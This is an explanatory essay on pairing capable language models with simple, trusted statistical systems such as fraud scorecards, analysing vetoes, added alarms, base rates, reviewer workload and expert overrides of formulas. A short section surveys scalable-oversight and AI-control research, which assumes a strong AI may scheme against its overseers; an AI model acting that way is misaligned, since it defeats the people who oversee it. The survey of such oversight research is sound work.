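# Capable AI models as monitors of simple, trusted statistical systems

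## What it means for a capable model to watch a simple one

Banks, hospitals and courts make many of their routine decisions with simple statistical systems, such as a scorecard that adds up points, a set of rules, or a risk score with a dozen inputs. Large language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots, can take in much more of a case than a scorecard can, including free text, but nobody can fully trace how such a model arrives at an answer. An institution that wants both the wider view and a traceable decision can keep using the simple system to decide and have the language model check the results.

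Suppose a bank uses a formula to score card payments at an online shop from 0 to 1, based on the amount, the hour, the country and the number of payments on the card that day. The bank stops payments that score 0.5 or more, so a payment that scores 0.31 goes through. A language model then processes the whole order record. *Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models for Interpretable Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2026) includes an example of such an analysis. The model's output listed that the order used a different card from several cancelled orders under the same email address, that the internet address had a neutral risk score, and that no payment with this card had ever succeeded. It described the order as looking like card testing, in which a thief tries stolen card numbers to find the ones that still work. The paper used the language model as the fraud detector itself, but here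 the same analysis would serve as a second opinion on a payment the formula had passed.

The formula is the *trusted model*, the simple, validated statistical system that makes the first decision. The language model is the *monitor*, the more capable and more opaque model that checks the trusted model or its outputs. The trusted model raises an *alarm* (banks call it an alert) when it flags a case for attention. It raised none for this payment. The bank has to decide in advance what should happen when the monitor disagrees with the trusted model.

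### The usual direction: the weaker party oversees

Research on AI safety mostly concerns the opposite arrangement, in which a trusted person or small model oversees a more capable system. This problem is called scalable oversight. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Bowman and colleagues defined it in 2022 as the challenge of overseeing systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires.

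Most of the proposed methods try to make up for that gap. In debate, two strong models argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. With human consultants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Another line of work, AI control, assumes that the strong system may work against its overseers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, lists among the open problems how to watch untrusted smarter systems with a combination of people and "relatively trusted weaker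 systems". In that literature, "trusted" means roughly that developers are confident the model is not scheming against them, whereas a scorecard is trusted when staff have tested it and can follow its calculations.

Control engineers worked on a similar asymmetry well before language models. In a dissertation, Crenshaw (2008) traces their solution, the Simplex architecture, to Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting example. Engineers have proved that a slow program, bubble sort, always sorts correctly, and they also have a much faster program that they cannot verify. They run the fast program through a small verified layer that lets it reorder items but not add, delete or change them. A quick pass down the list then checks that the items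 are in order. If they are not, or if the fast program overruns its time limit, bubble sort sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct however bad the fast program is.

A flight controller is harder to check, because often nobody can tell whether a single command is the right one. Sha proposes checking only whether the command would leave the aircraft in a state from which the simple controller could keep it stable. The Boeing 777 uses a similar design. Its normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, its secondary controller is based on the control laws of the older 747, and the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same structure for vehicles and drones that run on large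 AI models, and describes it as separating capability from authority. The learned controller proposes actions, but it can carry them out only while a monitor finds that the safety conditions are met.

### The reversed direction

With a language model behind a scorecard, competence moves to the overseer's side and transparency to the side of the system under oversight. Part of the usual problem then disappears. A formula with four inputs cannot obscure evidence as a consultant can, and anyone with the inputs can recompute its score. (A fraudster can still try to mislead both models, but that is a different adversary.)

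When a capable model watches a simple one, the problem shifts to the monitor. Sha's design depends on a check that is simpler than the thing it checks, just as checking that a list is sorted is easier than sorting it. No comparable test exists for whether a payment is honest, and the verdict comes from the monitor, the least transparent part of the system. The Singapore Consensus calls the lack of verified alignment in AI overseers a core research gap. That gap matters in a bank too, even if the worry there is more often error than subversion.

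Capability can still be separated from authority when a capable model monitors a simple one. A bank can use a monitor that it does not fully trust if it limits the effects of the monitor's verdicts. If the monitor can only send extra payments to a human reviewer, it cannot let through any fraud that the formula would have stopped, however poor its judgement, though it can still overload the reviewers. A monitor that can cancel the formula's alarms could let that fraud through.

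An early test of the reversed arrangement came from robotics. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) wrote a rule-based driving planner that stopped for stop signs and obeyed traffic lights, and ran it in a simulator. They then added scenes that made the rules misfire and the car stop somewhere unsafe, such as a stop sign printed on a billboard or a truck carrying a traffic light. Twice a second, an object detector listed the objects in the camera image, and a language model checked the list for anything that might confuse the car. The language model caught 46 of 50 anomalies. It also raised false alarms in 22% of the moments when no anomaly was in view, and in nearly half of the moments on ordinary drives past working traffic lights.

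The language model was text-davinci-003, which is long obsolete, so the error rates are only of historical interest, but the kind of error it caught still matters. The object detector correctly recognised a stop sign and the rule correctly required a stop, but the planner had no rule for another fact about the scene, which led to the mistake. (The planner was transparent, but the detector feeding it was a neural network, so only part of the watched system fits the description of a trusted model.) Loukas, Bassir and colleagues (2025) later collected 12 real cases of the same sort in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, including waving red and yellow flags that a car misidentified as changing traffic lights.

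### Why institutions keep the simple model

If the monitor is more competent than the simple model, whether it should replace that model depends on how far people can trust the monitor's judgement. The simple model has advantages regardless of how trustworthy that judgement is.

The mathematician Cook writes in *Three advantages of non-AI models* that a person can inspect each of a dozen parameters, and can list a statistical model's edge cases and deal with them. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes a longer case for simple models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), and calls it a myth that accuracy must fall as interpretability rises. Rudin argues that complex and simple methods often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful variables. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical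 grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while the ability to interpret results and correct the data brought significant improvements.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in parole and bail decisions. A list of three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest as well as COMPAS does. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries for each person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance (1 − 0.99^130) of containing at least one error.

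Rudin points out that COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is. Judges have to weigh that separately, and Rudin suspects that many do not know this. With a transparent model, they could see the omission. Someone designing a monitor can likewise check the formula's inputs to see what it cannot take into account, and so where a second reader might help.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) disputes the claim about accuracy. It reports that boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, now outperform simple models on credit benchmarks by a margin that lenders are unwilling to give up. Rudin would probably answer that a benchmark is a fixed dataset, and that the gains from interpretability come from going back to correct the data. That seems right, but it does not help a lender whose data are already clean. Many lenders use boosted trees, which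 their staff can test thoroughly but cannot read, so validation is the only basis for calling these models "trusted".

In most jurisdictions, rejected loan applicants also have some right to know the reasons, and a points table shows them directly. Hospitals care more about getting the same answer every time. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) uses language models to design a clinical checklist, but the finished checklist is fixed, with each item worth one point, and no language model runs at the bedside. The paper cites delay, cost and unreliability as reasons for not using one there.

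In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators, treats complexity as a source of risk. It says banks should validate a model by examining its design, comparing its outputs with what actually happened, monitoring it in use, and having independent experts challenge it. It does not cover generative AI or simple deterministic rules. So a bank that uses a language model to monitor a statistical scorecard has established guidance for the scorecard but only a general instruction to govern the language model appropriately. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the other two regulators, announces a request for information on how banks use AI. Breeden, in *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, doubts that validating first and deploying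 afterwards can work for language models, because they produce new content each time. Breeden recommends continuous monitoring and a fallback that is ready at short notice, and a bank whose scorecard still makes the decisions already has such a fallback.

### What a designer has to choose

In the payment example, the monitor watches single decisions. It can also examine the trusted model as a whole, looking for a wrong weight or a group of customers for whom the formula works badly, or it can watch for drift. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data drift, where the inputs move away from the data on which the model was built, from concept drift, where the relation between inputs and outcome changes. Honest customers starting to shop at night is an example of data drift. If thieves switch from large purchases to small ones, the relation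 between amount and fraud changes, which is concept drift. Drift in the inputs is useful to watch because the true outcomes are often not available while the model is running. *Feature Engineering for Agents* (2025) uses language models to monitor this drift. They check a deployed model's inputs one by one and can use another model to analyse the effect of any drift they find.

There is little evidence that any kind of monitor works in practice. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and 9 reported evaluations in live production.

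**What the monitor receives.** A monitor that gets only the formula's four inputs can do little more than recompute the formula less reliably. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, accounts for missing inputs in its scoring. A detector that reads only an agent's reasoning cannot catch a payee address swapped after the reasoning is finished, so the benchmark records "not applicable" instead of zero. Input quality also matters. In the driving experiment, when Elhafsi and colleagues replaced the object detector's faulty descriptions with correct ones, the same language model caught all 50 anomalies, and its false alarms fell from 22% to 8% of the harmless moments.

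Exact arithmetic is better left to ordinary code. *JevRisk* (2026), a system for assessing financial risk, uses code to compute the sums, counts and thresholds that regulators list, and uses a language model only for judgements such as what activity is normal for a given occupation. The designer must also decide whether to show the monitor the trusted model's score. A monitor that has the score can look for evidence that it is wrong, but may defer to it instead.

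Having the monitor read every case is the most expensive option, so an institution might call it only for uncertain ones. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) sets two thresholds on one fraud score. The bank approves payments below the lower threshold, blocks those above the upper one, and reviews the rest, which fall in the *uncertain band*. A monitor could do that review. This would make a *cascade*, in which a cheap method settles the clear cases and passes the others to a more expensive one. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) uses a similar approach for robots. A fast method compares each new observation with normal past experience, and a language model does slower reasoning only when the comparison finds something unusual. The drawback of a cascade is that the monitor never reads cases outside the uncertain band,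 which would include the payment that scored 0.31 if the band ran from 0.4 to 0.6.

At a minimum, the monitor attaches a note to the case, which leaves the outcome unchanged. Designers can also grant it three other powers, separately or together. *Escalation* lets it pass the case to a person, who decides it instead of either model. A *veto* lets it cancel an alarm that the trusted model raised. An *added alarm* lets it flag a case that the trusted model let pass, as with the payment above. These powers carry different risks. A mistaken veto lets a fraud through or leaves a sick patient without attention, while a mistaken added alarm takes up a reviewer's time and may delay an honest customer.

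### Four rates

Judging any of these designs requires four numbers. The simulated data in *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (2026) contain 201,295 payments, 1,792 of them fraudulent. Suppose a formula flags 1,434 of the fraudulent payments and 3,990 of the 199,503 legitimate ones.

- The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are truly positive: 1,792 of 201,295, or 0.89%.
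- *Sensitivity* is the share of true positives that the system flags: 1,434 of 1,792, or 80%.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags: 3,990 of 199,503, or 2%.
- *Positive predictive value*, also called precision, is the share of alarms that are correct: 1,434 of 5,424, or 26%.

Honest payments far outnumber fraudulent ones, so a formula that wrongly flags only one honest payment in fifty can still produce a queue in which nearly three out of four alarms are false. Calculating the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, also requires counting hits and false alarms in the same unit. Elhafsi and colleagues counted hits per stretch of driving and false alarms per half-second reading, so their figures don't give a positive predictive value.

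Vetoing alarms can only lower sensitivity and the false-positive rate, and adding alarms can only raise them. Suppose a monitor vetoes 3,000 of the 3,990 false alarms above and 100 of the 1,434 correct ones. Positive predictive value rises from 26% to 57%, but sensitivity falls from 80% to 74%, and 100 frauds that the formula had caught go through.

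## The arithmetic of false alarms

A veto shortens the review queue but lets some frauds through, and a bank can calculate in advance whether the trade-off is worthwhile. For example, a hypothetical bank handles one million payments, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are fraudulent. Its formula flags 80% of the fraudulent payments and 2% of the honest ones. That produces 800 correct alarms and 19,980 false ones, so only 3.9% of the alarms are correct.

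### Why rare events swamp a good detector

With 999 honest payments for every fraudulent one, the formula raises 25 false alarms for each correct one. Detecting more fraud would hardly improve that ratio, since only 4.8% of alarms would be correct even if the formula flagged every fraud. Halving the false-positive rate would help more, but would still raise the share of correct alarms to only 7.4%.

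*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Its example is a small site with 100,000 logged events a day, two of them intrusions. If the detector catches both and raises one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, about two thirds of its alarms are correct. At one per 1,000, it raises 100 false alarms a day and only about 2% of its alarms are correct, "by which time no one will care less when the alarm goes off". Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms is what limits such a system, and that false alarms should be measured against the number of intrusions a site expects. The base-rate fallacy is people's tendency to ignore the base rate when they judge these probabilities by intuition.

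That site was hypothetical, but measured rates are also low. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that only about 0.01% of the daily alarms at one large security operation were linked to a true attack. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) reports that 0.0056% of transfers on Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, ended in an accepted fraud claim. Unreported fraud would raise that figure, but at face value it means the invented bank's formula would be right about once in 450 alarms. Hospitals face the same problem. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* (Singla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) warns that a sepsis predictor can separate sick from well patients accurately and still have a modest positive predictive value.

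### What a veto does to the queue

Let p be the base rate, s1 the trusted model's sensitivity and f1 its false-positive rate. Out of all cases, a share p·s1 are correct alarms and a share (1−p)·f1 are false ones, so before any veto the positive predictive value is p·s1 / (p·s1 + (1−p)·f1). The monitor then goes through the alarms and keeps a share s2 of the correct ones and f2 of the false ones. Each term shrinks accordingly, and the positive predictive value becomes

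p·s1·s2 / (p·s1·s2 + (1−p)·f1·f2).

Suppose the bank's monitor keeps 95% of the correct alarms and 20% of the false ones. That leaves 760 correct alarms and 3,996 false ones, so 16% of the queue is now fraud. Overall sensitivity falls from 80% to 76%.

The same result is easier to see in odds. The odds that an alarm is correct are p/(1−p) times s1/f1 times s2/f2, which here is 1/999 × 40 × 4.75, or about 0.19. The monitor affects precision only by multiplying these odds by 4.75. In the security operation where 0.01% of alarms were real, that would raise the share of real alarms to only 0.05%.

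A monitor that kept 47.5% of the correct alarms and 10% of the false ones would have the same ratio, and so the same 16% precision, but it would discard more than half of the frauds the formula had caught. Precision is therefore a poor target for a veto, and the bank has to count the frauds it misses because of vetoes.

### When a veto pays

The monitor cancels 16,024 alarms, of which 15,984 were false and 40 were correct. If a review costs $20, the bank saves about $320,000 in reviews but misses 40 frauds. The veto saves money overall only if a missed fraud costs less than about $8,000.

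The rule behind this weighs two outcomes. Each veto of a false alarm saves one review. Each veto of a correct alarm costs the bank the fraud, less the review it did not pay for, and that net figure is the miss cost. Before the monitor's own running cost, vetoes pay when the share of vetoed alarms that were false exceeds

miss cost / (miss cost + review cost).

For a fraud of $2,000, a miss costs $1,980 and the required share of correct vetoes is 99%. The invented monitor's vetoes were right 99.75% of the time, so they save money. For a fraud of $10,000, the required share is 99.8%, so the same vetoes would lose money. Whether an accuracy above 99% is good enough therefore depends on the cost of a miss.

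Average costs can mislead. Reviewing the formula's full queue costs about $520 per fraud found, compared with about $125 for the shortened queue. But to find the last 40 frauds, the bank would have to review 16,024 alarms, at a cost of about $8,000 per fraud. The average over all vetoes can also hide a group of bad vetoes, so it is better to apply the rule to each type of alarm separately. Since a bank knows the amount of every payment, it can withhold the veto for payments above a certain amount.

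Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested language models in a simulated company network where rules and statistical baselines raised security alarms and a model could close any alarm it judged harmless. The models closed about 90% of the false alarms. They also closed every alarm on 31–44% of the attacks that the earlier stages had detected, so those attacks no longer appeared in the analysts' queue.

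The stronger model, Google's Gemini 4, kept about 69% of the detected attacks and 10% of the false alarms. Put those rates into the invented bank and 22% of the remaining alarms are correct, better than the 16% above. But the bank loses 248 frauds where it lost 40, and the veto now pays only if a missed fraud costs less than about $1,500. (The rates come from another field, and Canale counts attacks as whole cases but false alarms one by one, so this only illustrates how a monitor can look better and be worse.)

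To remedy this, Canale limited the model's veto with fixed rules. Alarms with a risk score of 0.9 or more went straight to analysts, as did some rare and severe signals, and the model could close the rest only if it reported at least 90% confidence. An improved set of detection rules caught 127 attacks, of which 25 then depended on the model's verdict. Gemini 4 cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day and missed none of the 25, although it missed 4 of 23 in three fresh simulations. The improved detection rules partly explain these results, because they usually raised several alarms per attack, so analysts could still see the attack if the model closed only one of them.

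Anyone who trains a monitor also sets its break-even point, knowingly or not. Canale trained a small model to either close alarms or pass them on. Closing an alarm earned a reward of 1 if it was false and −1 if the attack was real, while passing it on earned 0 if it was false and 0.5 if the attack was real. Closing therefore had the higher expected reward when the chance of an attack was below 40%. This reward weights a miss 1.5 times as heavily as a review, whereas the bank with $2,000 frauds would need a factor of 99. After training, the model wrongly closed 43–86% of alarms on unfamiliar types of attack, up from 36%. Canale suggests that the reward caused this but could not test that directly, and a heavier penalty for closing real attacks gave mixed results.

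Letting a language model veto alarms helps least when most of the alarms are already correct. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades*, had a language model check the findings of a program that scans websites for security holes. The scanner had flagged 91 cases and was right about 70 of them. The language model discarded 10 of the 21 false findings and 16 of the correct ones. This saves 26 reviews but misses 16 security holes, which is worthwhile only if missing a hole is less bad than doing 1.6 extra reviews, and that is hard to imagine. The sample is small and the rates are rough, but they would have to improve enormously for the veto to be worthwhile.

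### Measuring the monitor on the right cases

The shares s2 and f2 describe how the monitor handles payments that the formula has already flagged. A test on ordinary payments gives different numbers, because the honest payments that a formula flags are unusual. They are large, foreign, or made at three in the morning, and the same features may well make them look like fraud to the monitor too.

A medical example shows how large the difference can be. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, examined data on patients who took a stool test for bowel cancer twice. The repeat test was positive for 111 (8.5%) of 1,299 people without cancer, but for 63 (49%) of the 129 among them whom the first test had wrongly flagged. Applying the 8.5% rate to those 129 people would give an estimate of 11 repeat false alarms, but the actual number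 was nearly six times that.

This is close to the worst case, because it was the same test both times. A monitor with information that the formula lacks should repeat fewer of the formula's mistakes, which is a good reason to give it different inputs. Still, suppose the bank had measured its 20% on a random sample of honest payments, and the monitor kept 50% of the false alarms. Then 9,990 false alarms would remain in the queue instead of 3,996, and 7% of the queue would be fraud instead of 16%.

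Sensitivity can shift as well. When Sun and colleagues ran GLM-4, one of their language models, on all 200 test cases, it flagged every real hole and 85% of the harmless cases. On the cases the scanner had flagged, it kept only 77% of the real holes and 52% of the false findings. The instructions and evidence also differed between the two runs, so the change of cases does not explain the whole gap. But a designer who relied on the result for all 200 cases would have expected the veto to discard no real holes.

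*Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* (Pokharel, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual case, in which two tests tend to agree, so the later test is more sensitive among people who tested positive on the earlier one and less sensitive among those who tested negative. A bank's monitor will likewise tend to recognise the blatant frauds that the formula caught and do worse on the subtle ones that the formula missed. Statisticians can correct for the overlap by adding a covariance term to the product of the two sensitivities, as *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* does for tests of a sheep disease. The bank doesn't need this correction if it measures s2 and f2 directly on flagged cases, but to do that it must be able to find out how the vetoed cases turned out.

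### Adding alarms is a different problem

The bank's formula leaves 979,220 payments unflagged, and 200 of those are fraudulent. Suppose the monitor checks all of them and flags half of the frauds and 1% of the honest payments. It raises about 9,890 new alarms, of which only 100, or about 1%, are correct, even though its false-positive rate is half the formula's. Reviewing these alarms costs about $198,000, or nearly $2,000 for each fraud found.

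| Design | Alarms to review | Frauds among them | Share correct | Review bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 20,780 | 800 | 3.9% | $415,600 |
| With vetoes | 4,756 | 760 | 16.0% | $95,120 |
| With added alarms | 30,670 | 900 | 2.9% | $613,400 |
| With both | 14,646 | 860 | 5.9% | $292,920 |

At these rates, a bank that lets the model both veto the formula's alarms and add its own catches 60 more frauds than it would with the formula alone. It also spends about 30% less on reviews, because the vetoes save more than the added alarms cost.

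The monitor's two powers need different settings, though. The veto was useful with a monitor that rated 20% of the honest payments in the queue as suspicious. At that rate, the monitor would raise about 196,000 false alarms on the payments that the statistical system did not flag.

Prior odds account for the difference. With $20 reviews and $2,000 frauds, a review is worth its price when the chance of fraud is above 1%, whichever model raised the alarm. A flagged payment starts at 3.9%. To justify a veto, the monitor needs evidence that lowers the chance below 1%, so the evidence must be about four times as common among honest flagged payments as among fraudulent ones. An unflagged payment starts at about 0.02%, or one in 4,900, and raising it above 1% takes evidence about 49 times as common among frauds as among honest payments. A language model that only answers "suspicious" or "not suspicious"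 applies a fixed standard of evidence, and no single standard suits both tasks. A monitor that gave accurate probabilities could use the same 1% cut-off for both, but only if those probabilities took into account whether the formula had flagged the payment.

Pokharel and colleagues calculated the same contrast for Covid testing, using a quick antigen test (70% sensitivity, 3% false positives) and a slower PCR test (90% sensitivity, 2% false positives) and assuming that the tests err independently. Among 100,000 people of whom 20,000 are infected, the antigen test alone finds 14,000 infections and raises 2,400 false alarms. Retesting the positives with PCR leaves 12,600 infections and only 48 false alarms. Retesting the negatives instead finds 5,400 more infections and adds 1,552 false alarms, so 78% of the new alarms are correct. At the paper's lower infection rate, 50 in 100,000, the same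 formulas show that retesting the negatives finds 13 or 14 more infections and adds about 1,940 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of the new alarms are correct.

### Reviewers' time

All these sums assume that somebody reviews every alarm. Suppose a review takes six minutes, the median that Zeimarani and colleagues assume in their simulation of Pix, and the bank has 1,000 reviewer hours. That is enough for 10,000 reviews, fewer than half of the formula's 20,780 alarms. If staff take alarms in random order, they reach about 385 of the 800 frauds. With the vetoes in place they finish the queue in under 500 hours and reach all 760. Here the veto nearly doubles the number of frauds caught, because the 40 frauds it loses are far fewer than those the reviewers would never have got to. (If staff started with the highest scores, the formula alone would do better than 385.)

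So the $8,000 break-even holds only for a bank with enough reviewers. A bank that is short of them should set the cost of a review at the value of what the reviewer could otherwise have found in those six minutes, which may be much more than $20. Canale similarly reports the share of attacks found within a fixed number of false alarms. Simple signature rules found 73% of attacks if analysts could handle 4,640 false alarms a day, and 1% if they could handle only 100.

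The timing of reviewers' shifts matters as well as their total hours. A Brazilian bank may hold a suspicious Pix transfer for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, after which the transfer goes through. In a simulation by Zeimarani and colleagues, 52% of alarms expired under one fixed rule when staff were spread evenly over the day. Matching shifts to the arrival of alarms cut that to 2% with the same total hours. Halving the team also changed the best rule from one with fixed thresholds and automatic blocks to one that became more selective as the queue grew. The review times and reviewers' accuracy are assumptions, so the direction of these results is more believable than the percentages.

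Reviewers also differ in the errors they make. Alves, Leitão and Jesus (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, assigned fraud cases according to each reviewer's likely errors, the cost of those errors and a cap on workload. This cut the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods, though the reviewers were simulated.

### Reviewers' attention

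A reviewer who opens a fraudulent payment may still approve it. Zeimarani and colleagues assume that reviewers stop 55% of scams in which the victim authorised the transfer. On that assumption, reviewers would have stopped only 22 of the 40 vetoed frauds, and the veto's break-even rises from $8,000 to about $14,600.

If false alarms make reviewers less attentive, the case for a veto is even stronger. Axelsson expected this effect, based on research on power stations and other industrial plants, but knew of no experiments in computer security. Better measurements have since come from medicine. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed 1.27 million reminders that software showed to 112 clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10%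 less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

In that study, acceptance was lower when clinicians received more reminders per visit and when more of those reminders were repeats. The results did not support two common explanations of alert fatigue, since clinicians with more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over the months. The study is observational, so patients who trigger many reminders may differ in other ways, but it suggests that a monitor could help just by removing duplicate alerts, with almost no risk of missing a fraud.

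The most direct evidence that false alarms can cancel out a detector's benefit comes from bowel examinations. *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* followed about 3,000 patients whose doctors worked with one of two image-recognition systems or with none. Both systems had found every growth in tests on their own. Only the one with fewer false positives significantly increased the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth. (The systems may have differed in other respects too.)

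Smaller and weaker studies support the same conclusion. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, 15 carers using alarm limits adjusted to the patient responded to a larger share of alarms than 15 carers using the default limits. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found mainly negative effects of alarms in 30 of 48 studies, and staff in some hospitals had switched the alarms off.

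None of these studies measured fraud reviewers, but a bank would need only a modest effect. The hypothetical veto removes 5% of the frauds from the queue. If reviewers recognise 80% of the frauds in the long queue, they need to recognise a little over 84% in the short one for the bank to stop more fraud with the veto. A bank can test whether reviewers improve this much by planting known frauds in queues of different lengths.

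### What the monitor costs to run

In Canale's experiments, a language model took 0.9 to 6.1 seconds per alarm and cost between $0.0008 and $0.009. At those prices, checking the invented bank's 20,780 alarms would cost less than $200 and save $320,000 on reviews. Checking the 979,220 silent payments would cost between about $800 and $9,000, which is still much less than the $198,000 needed to review the resulting alarms. Longer case files and models that run their own searches cost more, but the price of a call would have to rise a great deal to affect the choice.

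Delay is the harder constraint, and it mostly affects added alarms. A veto applies to payments that are already on hold, so a few seconds make no difference. To add alarms in time to stop a payment, the monitor has to check every payment before it settles, which makes every honest customer wait. A bank could instead run the check after settlement, but then an alarm can only start an attempt to recover the money. On Pix, the recovery procedure returned 9% of the money in accepted claims in 2025. An immediate alarm should recover more than a victim's report days later, but in one case that Brazil's central bank documented, the thieves' accounts passed the money on within two to four minutes.

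## When experts override a formula, and a test on parole decisions

The figures for the invented bank assumed that a monitor can tell many of the formula's mistakes from its correct results. Long before language models existed, psychologists were testing whether people can do this, and parole was one of the first decisions they studied. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 parolees by the sociologist Burgess. He listed 21 factors, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were in each prisoner's favour. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure.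 The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, whereas the count gave a prediction for everyone.

### Clinical against statistical prediction

The psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, gathered about 20 comparisons of the two methods. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the facts in their head. In statistical (or actuarial) prediction, a fixed rule combines them. The rule did at least as well as the expert in every comparison, though many of the rules were crude.

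Experts did not outperform a formula even when they had more information. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted first-year grades after interviewing each student and reading test results, an interviewer's notes and an eight-page personal form. An equation that used only an aptitude score and the high-school record was about as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

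Grove and four colleagues published a much larger review in 2000. It covered 136 studies and counted a difference between the methods only if it was at least about as large as 60% correct against 50%. By Grove and Meehl's summary, the formula did better in 64 studies, the two methods were about equal in 64, and the experts did better in 8, which had no obvious feature in common. In most of the studies, the experts had all the formula's information and more, as would a monitor that processes the whole file. However, the review left out some comparisons in which experts could decline to judge difficult cases, so it provides little evidence about experts who intervene only when sure.

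Meehl did allow one kind of exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor's doctor then says that the professor has just broken a leg. No sensible person would still rely on the formula, which has no input for broken legs because hardly anyone in the data had one. A *broken-leg case* is one with a rare, decisive fact that the formula has no input for. The example is convincing because anyone can check whether a leg is broken, and because a broken leg settles the question almost regardless of anything else about the professor.

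### Why people find too many exceptions

In a 1989 review, *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are allowed to override a formula do so too often, so more of their changes are wrong than right. The odds calculation for vetoes helps to explain why. If a formula's yes-or-no predictions are right 80% of the time, the odds that it is wrong about a given person are 1 to 4. If both kinds of error are equally bad, an expert should reverse the prediction only when some further fact makes an error more likely than not. To do that, the fact has to be more than four times as common among the formula's errors as among its correct predictions.

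A fact that is twice as common among the formula's errors as among its correct predictions is evidence of an error, but it raises the chance of one only from 20% to 33%, so the expert should still follow the formula. Most files probably contain such a fact, and very few contain one as decisive as a broken leg.

The best field evidence comes from bail decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges in a large US city who see a risk score and a recommendation before deciding whom to release until trial. The judges are supposed to release most defendants while limiting missed court dates and new arrests. Stricter judges will have fewer of these failures simply because they release fewer people, so the study compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's release rate.

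That comparison needs outcomes for people the algorithm would have released and the judge detained, and those outcomes don't exist. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random. More lenient judges released people whom stricter ones would have detained, and the economists extrapolated from the differences to estimate the missing outcomes.

At the same release rates, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

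The good and bad judges overrode about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so telling everyone to override less would not turn a bad judge into a good one. They seem to differ in which additional facts they act on. The weaker judges gave too much weight to things like an out-of-state address, which predicts little. After a case in which some other defendant committed a serious violent offence while on release, they also detained more low-risk people, with no detectable improvement in misconduct. In a survey, the better judges put much more emphasis on mental health, substance abuse and money, and the weaker ones on demographic factors such as race. (This part of the evidence is more suggestive than the headline numbers.)

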